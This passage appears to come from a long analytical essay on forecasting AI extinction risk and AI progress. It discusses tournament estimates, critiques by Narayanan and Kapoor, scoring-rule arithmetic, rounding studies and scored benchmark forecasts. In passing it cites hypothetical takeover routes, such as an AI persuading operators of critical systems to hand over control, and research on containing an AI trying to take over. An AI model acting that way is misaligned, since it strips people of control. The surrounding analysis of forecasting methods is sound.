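Eighty participants were experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 were superforecasters. (The institute's summary gives these two totals the other way round, but its breakdown of the experts by field adds up to 80.) For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the AI experts and the superforecasters gave these estimates:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
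|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less, so the highest quarter of estimates were at least 48 times the lowest quarter. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither the experts' nor the superforecasters' forecasts much.

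The participants also wrote down their reasoning, which Narayanan and Kapoor find more informative than the numbers. They consider most of it the kind of speculation anyone might engage in. Participants suggested, for example, that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, that it might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold and accidentally kill everyone, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they deny that it makes one person's hunch more credible than another's.

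A better model wouldn't fully solve this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that any estimate of an existential risk must allow for its own errors, and that this allowance often matters more than anything else when the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but argue that no model can give the probability that it is wrong, or the size of the risk if it is. They conclude that anyone who follows Bostrom's advice will end up with a guess, however good the model.

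A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, defended the use of such numbers in policy in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. They had complained that a second tournament might produce different figures. The product manager calls this an advantage, because a crowd's successive estimates show how its view of a risk changes. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The crowd put the probability at 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, newspapers told readers that an invasion probably wouldn't happen, that it was a "distinct possibility", and that it would not happen.

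The example shows that a crowd's probability can be more useful than a pile of articles. But invasions have precedents, news arrived constantly, and the question was settled within eleven weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that little evidence can change beliefs about AI extinction, and that the figures therefore mostly reflect the views people held when they joined the field. If so, a change in the crowd's figure might only mean that different people had joined.

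### Why the estimates spread so widely

titotal offers eight explanations for the spread, some of which suggest that the figures come partly from how people answer questions and not from what they think about AI. The most striking evidence is a pair of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

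titotal puts this down to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number one has just seen. The lightning example may have pulled people down. Percentages may equally have pulled them up, since in everyday life people seldom use percentages below 1%. The surveys can't show which format gives the better answer, only that at least one of the medians is badly wrong. They also tested the general public, and superforecasters and AI experts have more practice with small probabilities or more settled views. The effect on them is probably smaller, but a much smaller effect could still outweigh the eightfold gap between their medians.

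Some errors come from a mistaken idea of modesty. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years. Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, feels that 99% confidence in "no" would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Ed's ignorance should make him unsure of the number, but it doesn't make an eruption more likely.

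Common knowledge sets no lower limit on the chance of extinction from AI, so an estimate can be wrong by almost any factor. As titotal notes, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within about five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Ordinary guesses are more constrained. For example, someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion.

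People also influence one another's estimates. If a well-known thinker gives a 5% probability in a report, others may start from 5%, and that figure may soon become the moderate position. A narrow spread of estimates would then be no more reassuring than a wide one. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

### Track records and rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons why a forecaster's record can't make up for an unexplained estimate of extinction risk. First, skill on one subject may not carry over to another. Nobody would believe that aliens are about to land because a good election forecaster said so. Second, forecasts for 2100 take too long to check, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. Third, overestimating the probability of very unlikely events hardly affects a forecaster's score.

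Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so if the true probability is one in a million, G says 1%. The events' true probabilities are distributed evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor work out how many forecasts it would take to have a 95% chance that F scores better than G. They do this for the Brier score and for the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

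G's floor is ε = 0.01. F and G differ only on questions whose true probability is below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those questions, F's expected advantage is of order ε in log score and ε² in Brier score, so averaged over all questions it is about ε² and ε³. Each forecaster's score also varies by luck from question to question, with a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N questions is uncertain by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage is detectable only if this uncertainty is much smaller than the advantage. That requires N of order 1/ε⁴ for the log score, or a hundred million questions, and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or a trillion.

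These figures are too high for a normal tournament, because they assume that F and G answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck affects them equally and cancels out. The calculation below covers this case, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider.

Take the log score and a question whose true probability p is below ε. If the event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − p on G. If it does happen, F loses ln(ε/p). Weighting these by their chances and averaging over all p between 0 and ε, F gains ε/4 per question of this kind. On all other questions the two scores are identical, so over the whole set:

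mean advantage of F per question: m ≈ ε × ε/4 = ε²/4

variance of the difference per question: v ≈ ε × ε/4 = ε²/4

The variance comes almost entirely from the few unlikely events that do happen. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the total advantage Nm must be about 1.645 times its standard deviation √(Nv), which gives

N ≈ 2.7 × v/m² ≈ 11/ε² ≈ 108,000.

The same steps for the Brier score give m ≈ ε³/3, v ≈ ε⁴/3 and N ≈ 81,000. About 1,080 of the 108,000 questions would have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those events would happen, so the result is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

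About 100,000 shared questions would be enough, which is a thousand times fewer than Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the log score and ten million times fewer than their figure for the Brier score. Their conclusion still holds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only 38 near-term questions by mid-2025. A tournament that asked only about events with a chance below 1% would need about a thousand questions, which is conceivable, but it would detect only forecasters who never give a probability below 1%. Detecting one who never goes below 1 in 10,000 would take about a hundred thousand questions about events less likely than 1 in 10,000. Forecasters who passed would still not have shown any skill at predicting AI extinction in particular.

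The Metaculus manager suggests a more practical test, which is to put less trust in people who dismiss the risk if they keep being surprised by AI progress. This is reasonable, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, as it reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On that evidence, nobody can use the participants' records to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

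Researchers have also looked for a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) favours reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The tournament used it for its long-range questions. The idea is that if all forecasters try hard to find the truth, the truth is the best guide to what the others will say. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would work for AI extinction, where extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. Forecasters in a later tournament could also do well by repeating the first tournament's published medians, which would bring their estimates closer together without anyone having learned anything.

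### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are inflated, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. There is some support for this in the tournament, where about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a shared bias, because it only removes errors that differ from person to person.

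A more general tendency could also make these estimates too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises evidence from psychology that people overestimate the chances of rare events and underestimate the chances of very likely ones. This would justify lowering the estimates only if AI extinction is unlikely, which the two sides dispute. If the true chance were 95%, the same tendency would make the estimates too low.

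Scoring rules may add to the problem. Under the log score, someone who says 0% about an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while someone who says 1% about a one-in-a-million event loses almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster who is unsure should report something toward the top of her range. They add in a note that, more exactly, the rules reward her for reporting the mean of the probabilities she considers possible, although the median might be closer to what people mean by her true belief.

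### One number and the distribution behind it

The mean and the median can be very far apart. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, all of which must happen. For each step, a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the probability is 1% or 90%, and the answer for one step tells her nothing about the others. The steps can then combine in these ways:

| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this combination | Risk of catastrophe |
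|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.009% |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.0001% |

The mean risk is 9.4%, and nearly all of it comes from the top row. The median is below 1%, because the risk is 0.81% or less in seven cases out of eight. If the forecaster reports only the mean, readers can't tell that she expects the risk to be either negligible or very large, and almost certainly not close to 9.4%.

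For a single decision taken now, the mean is the right figure. Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and a safeguard costing 5 units would prevent it. The expected loss without the safeguard is 9.4 units, so the safeguard is worth buying. Someone who used the median would put the expected loss below 1 unit and decline to buy it. To that extent, a scoring rule that rewards forecasters for reporting the mean does not inflate the risk.

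The rest of the distribution matters if the buyer can learn more before deciding. Suppose a study could reveal which row of the table is true. The buyer would then pay for the safeguard only in the top row and accept the small risks in the others. The average cost, including the remaining risk, would fall from 5 units to about 0.9, so the study would be worth up to 4.1 units. A forecaster who was sure that the risk was exactly 9.4% would have no use for the study.

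*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist, applies this idea to AI. It was an entry in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder that put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 15% if AGI is built, and said an estimate of 3% would greatly change its plans. The essay uses a chain of six steps adapted from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, including whether safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones and whether an AI that misbehaves could disempower humanity. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%.

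The essay then builds 5,000 artificial forecasts, drawing one person's answer at random for each step. A single low answer makes the product small, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it, because no probability is higher than 100%. The risk was below 3% in about half of the forecasts and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The essay concludes from this that the world is more likely than not to be one where the risk is below 3%. Its headline estimate of 1.6% is a geometric mean, which gives very low values much more weight than an ordinary average does.

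Readers correctly objected that 1.6% can't be the probability of a catastrophe. The essay's results include a 5% chance of living in a world where the risk is at least 50%, which alone contributes at least 2.5 percentage points. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 forecasts was about 9.6%, which is the figure to use for a bet.

Even 9.6% may be too low, because drawing each step from a different person assumes that the steps are unrelated. One reader imagined two experts, Aida, who gives each of the six steps 10%, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. Mixing their answers step by step lowers the mean to 2.6%, although neither has changed their answers. The effect was smaller in the real survey, where the essay's author got a mean of 17.3% by multiplying each person's own six answers together.

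Others objected to the chain itself because it assumes that a catastrophe needs everything to go wrong in one particular order, while they think there are many separate routes to disaster. A chain can also mislead when its steps are real. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Trump won the nomination, and Silver had probably overlooked that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

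The essay's advice to funders is more convincing than its headline. It recommends spending more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, starting with the study in the example above, on whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. But the spread in the survey shows only how far 42 people disagreed, and there may be no study that can settle their disagreement before a decision is due.

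### When governments act on the figures

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should have to justify the probabilities they base policy on, especially when a policy imposes large and unequal burdens. People can ignore a racing tipster's unexplained odds, but they have to live with a government's policy. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would require companies and users to give up something valuable because of a speculative risk.

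The figures matter if officials weigh costs against benefits. For a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, raising the probability from 0.01% to 1% raises the expected deaths from 100,000 to 10 million. The higher figure could justify drastic measures, even a halt to AI development, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth. If officials count the future generations that extinction would prevent, almost any probability above zero makes AI risk the top priority. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite.

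Officials who are given a probability of AI catastrophe may not use it in a calculation at all. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They say experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, and they would rather leave the numbers out.

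The Metaculus manager makes the usual reply that words are vaguer than numbers, and cites Narayanan and Kapoor's own use of "negligible". The manager adds that when people revise their numbers after an event, the size of the change shows how much they had expected it. In the manager's example, one person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million, and another at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises her estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it 80%, goes up only to 10.2%.

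The first person's figures are inconsistent. If she sees a 1% chance of an event that would raise her estimate to one in a thousand, her estimate should already be at least one in 100,000, ten times what she said. The mistake somewhat supports the reply, since nobody could have found it if she had said "very unlikely". But Narayanan and Kapoor object to the basis of the numbers rather than their consistency.

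A harder objection is that if estimates of the risk are unreliable, so are Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims about it. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and the Metaculus manager asked by how much restrictions would increase it. They promise an argument in a later essay. They also place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. Because those people cite high estimates and so must defend them, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. This is a view about what a state owes its citizens, and someone who thinks a state owes them protection from poorly understood dangers could place the burden on developers instead. Narayanan and Kapoor propose policies that make sense across a range of estimates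 and do some good even if the risk is negligible, though the same reader wanted the policies to make sense if the risk is high, too.

Narayanan and Kapoor are much more accepting of forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, than of forecasts of AI catastrophe. Milestones occur often enough for forecasters to build a track record, and a government preparing for economic disruption doesn't need to satisfy every reasonable person that its forecast is right. Their concern is how the questions are worded. When they wrote, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would prefer forecasts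 of changes in the labour market or of military spending on AI, which would be more informative for a government but are harder to define and measure.

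## Evidence on whether precise forecasts are more accurate than vague ones

The critics' second premise is that a number for something deeply uncertain conveys more than anyone knows. If so, making the number vaguer should not make it less accurate. Researchers can test this with a large set of forecasts on questions whose answers are now known. They round the forecasts to about the coarseness of everyday words and check whether accuracy falls.

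Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) ran this test on foreign policy, where experts have long resisted using numbers, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion.

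Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, defends vague wording. He thinks numbers can suggest a precision that doesn't exist, and asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from expressing greater conviction. Rounding might also improve forecasts, because people tend to be overconfident and rounding makes their most extreme figures less extreme.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

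The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. In the data, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. They did this with different numbers of bins to represent different kinds of vague language. Dividing the scale into two bins represents phrases like "we judge", which imply only that a statement is probably true. Three bins represent low, moderate and high confidence, and seven represent a scale of phrases that American intelligence analysts have used, from "remote" to "almost certain".

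Suppose a forecaster gave Vladimir Putin a 95% chance of winning Russia's 2012 presidential election, one of the tournament's subjects. If he wins, her Brier score is 0.05², or 0.0025. Rounding to two bins changes her 95% to 75%, the middle of the upper half, and her score becomes 0.25², or 0.0625.

| Scale | 95% becomes | Score if he wins | Score if he loses | Average score if the true chance is 95% |
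|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figure | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| Seven bins | 92.9% | 0.0051 | 0.8622 | 0.0480 |
| Three bins | 83.3% | 0.0278 | 0.6944 | 0.0611 |
| Two bins | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.0875 |

Putin won, so rounding would have worsened her score, but it would have reduced her penalty if he had lost. Over many forecasts, rounding worsens the score if such events happen at a rate nearer to the original figure than to the rounded one, and improves it if the rate is nearer to the rounded one. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, rounding worsens the score on average by the square of the distance it moves the forecast. With seven bins, no forecast moves by more than about 7 percentage points, so this average loss can't exceed about 0.005.

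Friedman and colleagues calculated the percentage change in the score on each question. The table gives the mean change across questions, with the median in brackets. The last column uses a newer official scale, which also has seven bins, but with much narrower bins at the ends ("almost certain" means 95% or more).

| | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Seven unequal bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
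| Untrained people working alone | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| All forecasters | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Very vague language clearly loses information, even in forecasts by the least skilled group. This counts against Lowenthal. For questions a few months ahead, it also counts against Keynes, who gave the prospect of a European war as one example of something nobody could put a probability on.

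With seven bins, however, ordinary forecasters lose almost no accuracy. The mean loss of 1.9% is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the median loss is. The results therefore support replacing "likely" with "about 80%" much more strongly than they support replacing 80% with 82%. The forecasters themselves mostly used round numbers, as 49% of their forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five.

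The superforecasters' average loss of 562% is so large partly because it is an average of percentages, which a few questions they got almost perfectly right can dominate. A score that goes from 0.001 to 0.0625, for example, rises by more than 6,000%. The 562% can't be the change in their mean score, which was 0.093. A score 562% worse would be about 0.62, but someone who always says 25% or 75% can't do worse than 0.5625. The median loss of 141.7% is a better guide to a typical question.

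Most of the benefit of precision came near the ends of the scale. Rounding forecasts into seven equal bins made superforecasters' scores 85.8% worse on average in the lowest and highest bins, but only 1.8% worse near 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the extreme forecasts made the mean Brier score slightly worse and the median slightly better. Under the harsher logarithmic score, it improved both the mean and the median. The best forecasters' fine distinctions between small probabilities are therefore useful, but other people's may reduce accuracy. The study's bins were far too wide to show whether anyone can tell 0.08% from 0.1%.

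Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins that forecasts could be rounded into without a detectable loss of accuracy. It averaged 6.1 across questions and 11.3 for individual superforecasters, whose bins would be about nine percentage points wide. Their regression implies between three and four bins for an average man in the sample who wasn't a superforecaster. These thresholds depend partly on how many forecasts someone made, since small losses are easier to detect with more data. Working in a team and an hour of training each raised the number of useful bins, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

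Friedman and colleagues rounded the numerical forecasts afterwards, so nobody in this study answered in words. They argue that an analyst has to place her belief on the number line before she can choose between "likely" and "very likely" on the official scale. But someone who has to answer in words might think about the question differently. The study measures what is lost when a reader receives a rounded version of an existing number.

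The other limits matter more for forecasts of AI. Every question had an answer that judges could check, and forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Results were broadly similar for shorter-range and longer-range forecasts, but every question had to resolve within the study.

### When rounding would help

Precise figures are worth keeping only if they are reasonably well calibrated. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found that many national security officials' figures are not. At four military colleges, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgments about whether statements were true. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

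Statements that the officials called 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements they called 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

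Rounding would often have made these officials' forecasts more accurate. With two bins, their 90% answers would have become 75%, much closer to the true rate of 57%, and their 10% answers would have become 25%, closer to the true rate of 32%. When forecasters are overconfident enough, greater precision can make their forecasts less accurate.

Friedman randomly assigned some of the officials to answer with the intelligence analysts' phrases, and they were still overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. Two minutes of reading about earlier officials' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better), which was still worse than giving every statement a 50% chance.

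The officials answered quickly and without research, so their real assessments may be better. Their forecasts were even more overconfident than their judgments about current facts, though one set of questions may have been harder than the other.

### From months to decades

The time horizon of a forecast made today for 2050 is more than a hundred times longer than the average in the Good Judgment Project. Little evidence exists for such long horizons. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser examined past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and few came with probabilities. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found very few public records of forecasts more than a year ahead.

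The accuracy of long-range forecasts is hard to infer from that of shorter ones. The blogger niplav compared forecasts on Metaculus and PredictionBook, a similar site. Forecasts made long before the outcome were generally less accurate than those made shortly before. Yet forecasts were generally more accurate on questions that took longer to resolve, perhaps because people ask easier questions about the distant future. The two effects work in opposite directions, and overall, accuracy had almost no correlation with how far ahead a forecast was made. niplav couldn't easily estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance.

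*The knowability of the future* covers about one million prediction-market contracts on four platforms, over periods from hours to years. It reports that market probabilities matched outcomes closely overall, even early on, when information was scarce. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) notes that the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

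*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that prices on the prediction market Kalshi tend to be too close to 50% more than a month before the outcome. Political prices can be badly off even later. A political contract trading at 70 cents a week before it resolves corresponds to a probability of about 83%. These traders are too cautious, the opposite of the error Friedman's officials made, so no standard correction exists for long-range forecasts.

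The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament extends the evidence to forecasts about three years ahead. On the 38 questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat continuing the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

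AI systems may soon provide many more forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their accuracy declines on other kinds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that human crowds are well calibrated on short, clearly worded questions, but that nobody knows whether this carries over to AGI, whose arrival people could dispute even after the fact.

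### The scored record on AI

Some AI forecasts have now come due, mainly those about benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and company revenue. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected much slower progress than occurred. On three language and mathematics benchmarks, and on whether AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, they gave these probabilities to what happened:

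| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecaster who gives 9.3% to something that happens may have been unlucky. Four surprises in the same direction look worse, although they are not independent, because unexpectedly fast improvement in language models contributed to all of them. The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and in 2024 machines captured only 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

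A group that followed AI more closely did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some AI experience and half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the results as follows:

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
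| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, with one overestimate. The revenue forecast was off by nearly half, even though it was made only a year ahead. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the error, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct figure would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

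Forecasts for 2026 have again mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the latest survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

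In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

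Todd's own record is mixed. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. His forecast was lower than the 40% that respondents to the earlier survey had expected a year sooner. He blames two mistakes. He wasn't sure that a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully understood that, on the curve benchmarks tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

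The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. He had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

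Todd's review may exaggerate how slow forecasts were in general, because he wrote it before the year ended. A year-end forecast that events have already overtaken counts as a miss, but one that may turn out too high, such as his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, can't be counted yet. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows a related distortion on Metaculus. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can close early with a "yes", but a "no" usually has to wait until 2030. Until then, events that happened will be overrepresented among the closed questions. Only 35 of the 2,018 events in that dataset had closed early in this way, yet they visibly changed the measured calibration. The survey forecasts for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, because their date has passed.

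Some forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027* contained many dated predictions, and in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They raised this to about 75% in July. Yet even this scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's account, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

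### Risk and social impact

Forecasts of what AI will do to society are harder to score, and the few results so far don't show the same consistent underestimation. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and the figure was about 0.6%. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But forecasters could have been right for the wrong reason, since most also expected weaker AI.

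Survey respondents also forecast the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its own models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers would rise from medium to high in 2025, and it did. But OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks during the year, so another question had no answer. The risk levels are also a company's classification of its own models, which is only indirect evidence about harm.

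The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks about social impact more directly, using a ten-level scale on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among participants who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These figures show how opinion changed, but nobody can check the forecasts until 2040, and even then someone will have to judge whether AI resembles electricity more than agriculture. The 2022 tournament handled a similar problem by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That question will have a clear answer, though it will depend partly on Bostrom. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm it, and experts 9%.

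Accuracy on the scored questions can't yet show whom to believe on the unscored ones. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy didn't correlate with beliefs about existential risk. Likewise, in the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform all human workers by 2030 were about as accurate on the scored questions as people who expected this later. One reason may be that a person can correctly predict rapid progress on benchmarks and still doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

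### What the underestimates imply

Critics can fairly say that many of these numbers were wrong, mostly in the same direction. A funder that relied on superforecasters' 2022 figures would have prepared for slower progress than actually occurred, and the forecasters' excellent record in world politics would have made it more likely to trust those figures.

Defenders can reply that people know the size and direction of the error because forecasters wrote down figures. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025. Such corrections are risky, though, because nobody knows in advance whether the next forecast will be too high or too low. A forecaster who had learned from AI that experts expect new technology to progress too slowly would have made even worse forecasts about hydrogen.

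The defenders also credit numbers with some benefits that come from asking clear questions. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checks a November 2024 claim by Zitron, a prominent AI sceptic, that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, so readers can tell he was wrong even though he gave no probability. Less extreme claims are much harder to check when they are worded vaguely.

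Numerical forecasts can show differences in accuracy that words like "unlikely" would hide. On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. With only two bins, "likely" and "unlikely", both groups would have said "unlikely", and nobody could tell that the experts had been less wrong. Seven equal bins are enough to separate them. The decimal places add nothing, because 25% and 10% would show the same difference.

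## How growth models turn assumptions into precise forecasts

A modeller chooses a growth model's equations and inputs, then calculates the forecast from them. Because nobody guessed the figure directly, it can look better founded than the median opinion of a panel. But economists have published very different results for AI, even when they all calculated correctly. Haskel and Corrado cite projections that AI will add between 0.12 and 3.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. Models of explosive growth give figures about ten times the top of that range.

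### Acemoglu's low estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a saving on one task benefits the economy in proportion to the task's share of it. If processing invoices makes up 2% of an economy and AI cuts its cost by 10%, the whole economy saves 0.2%.

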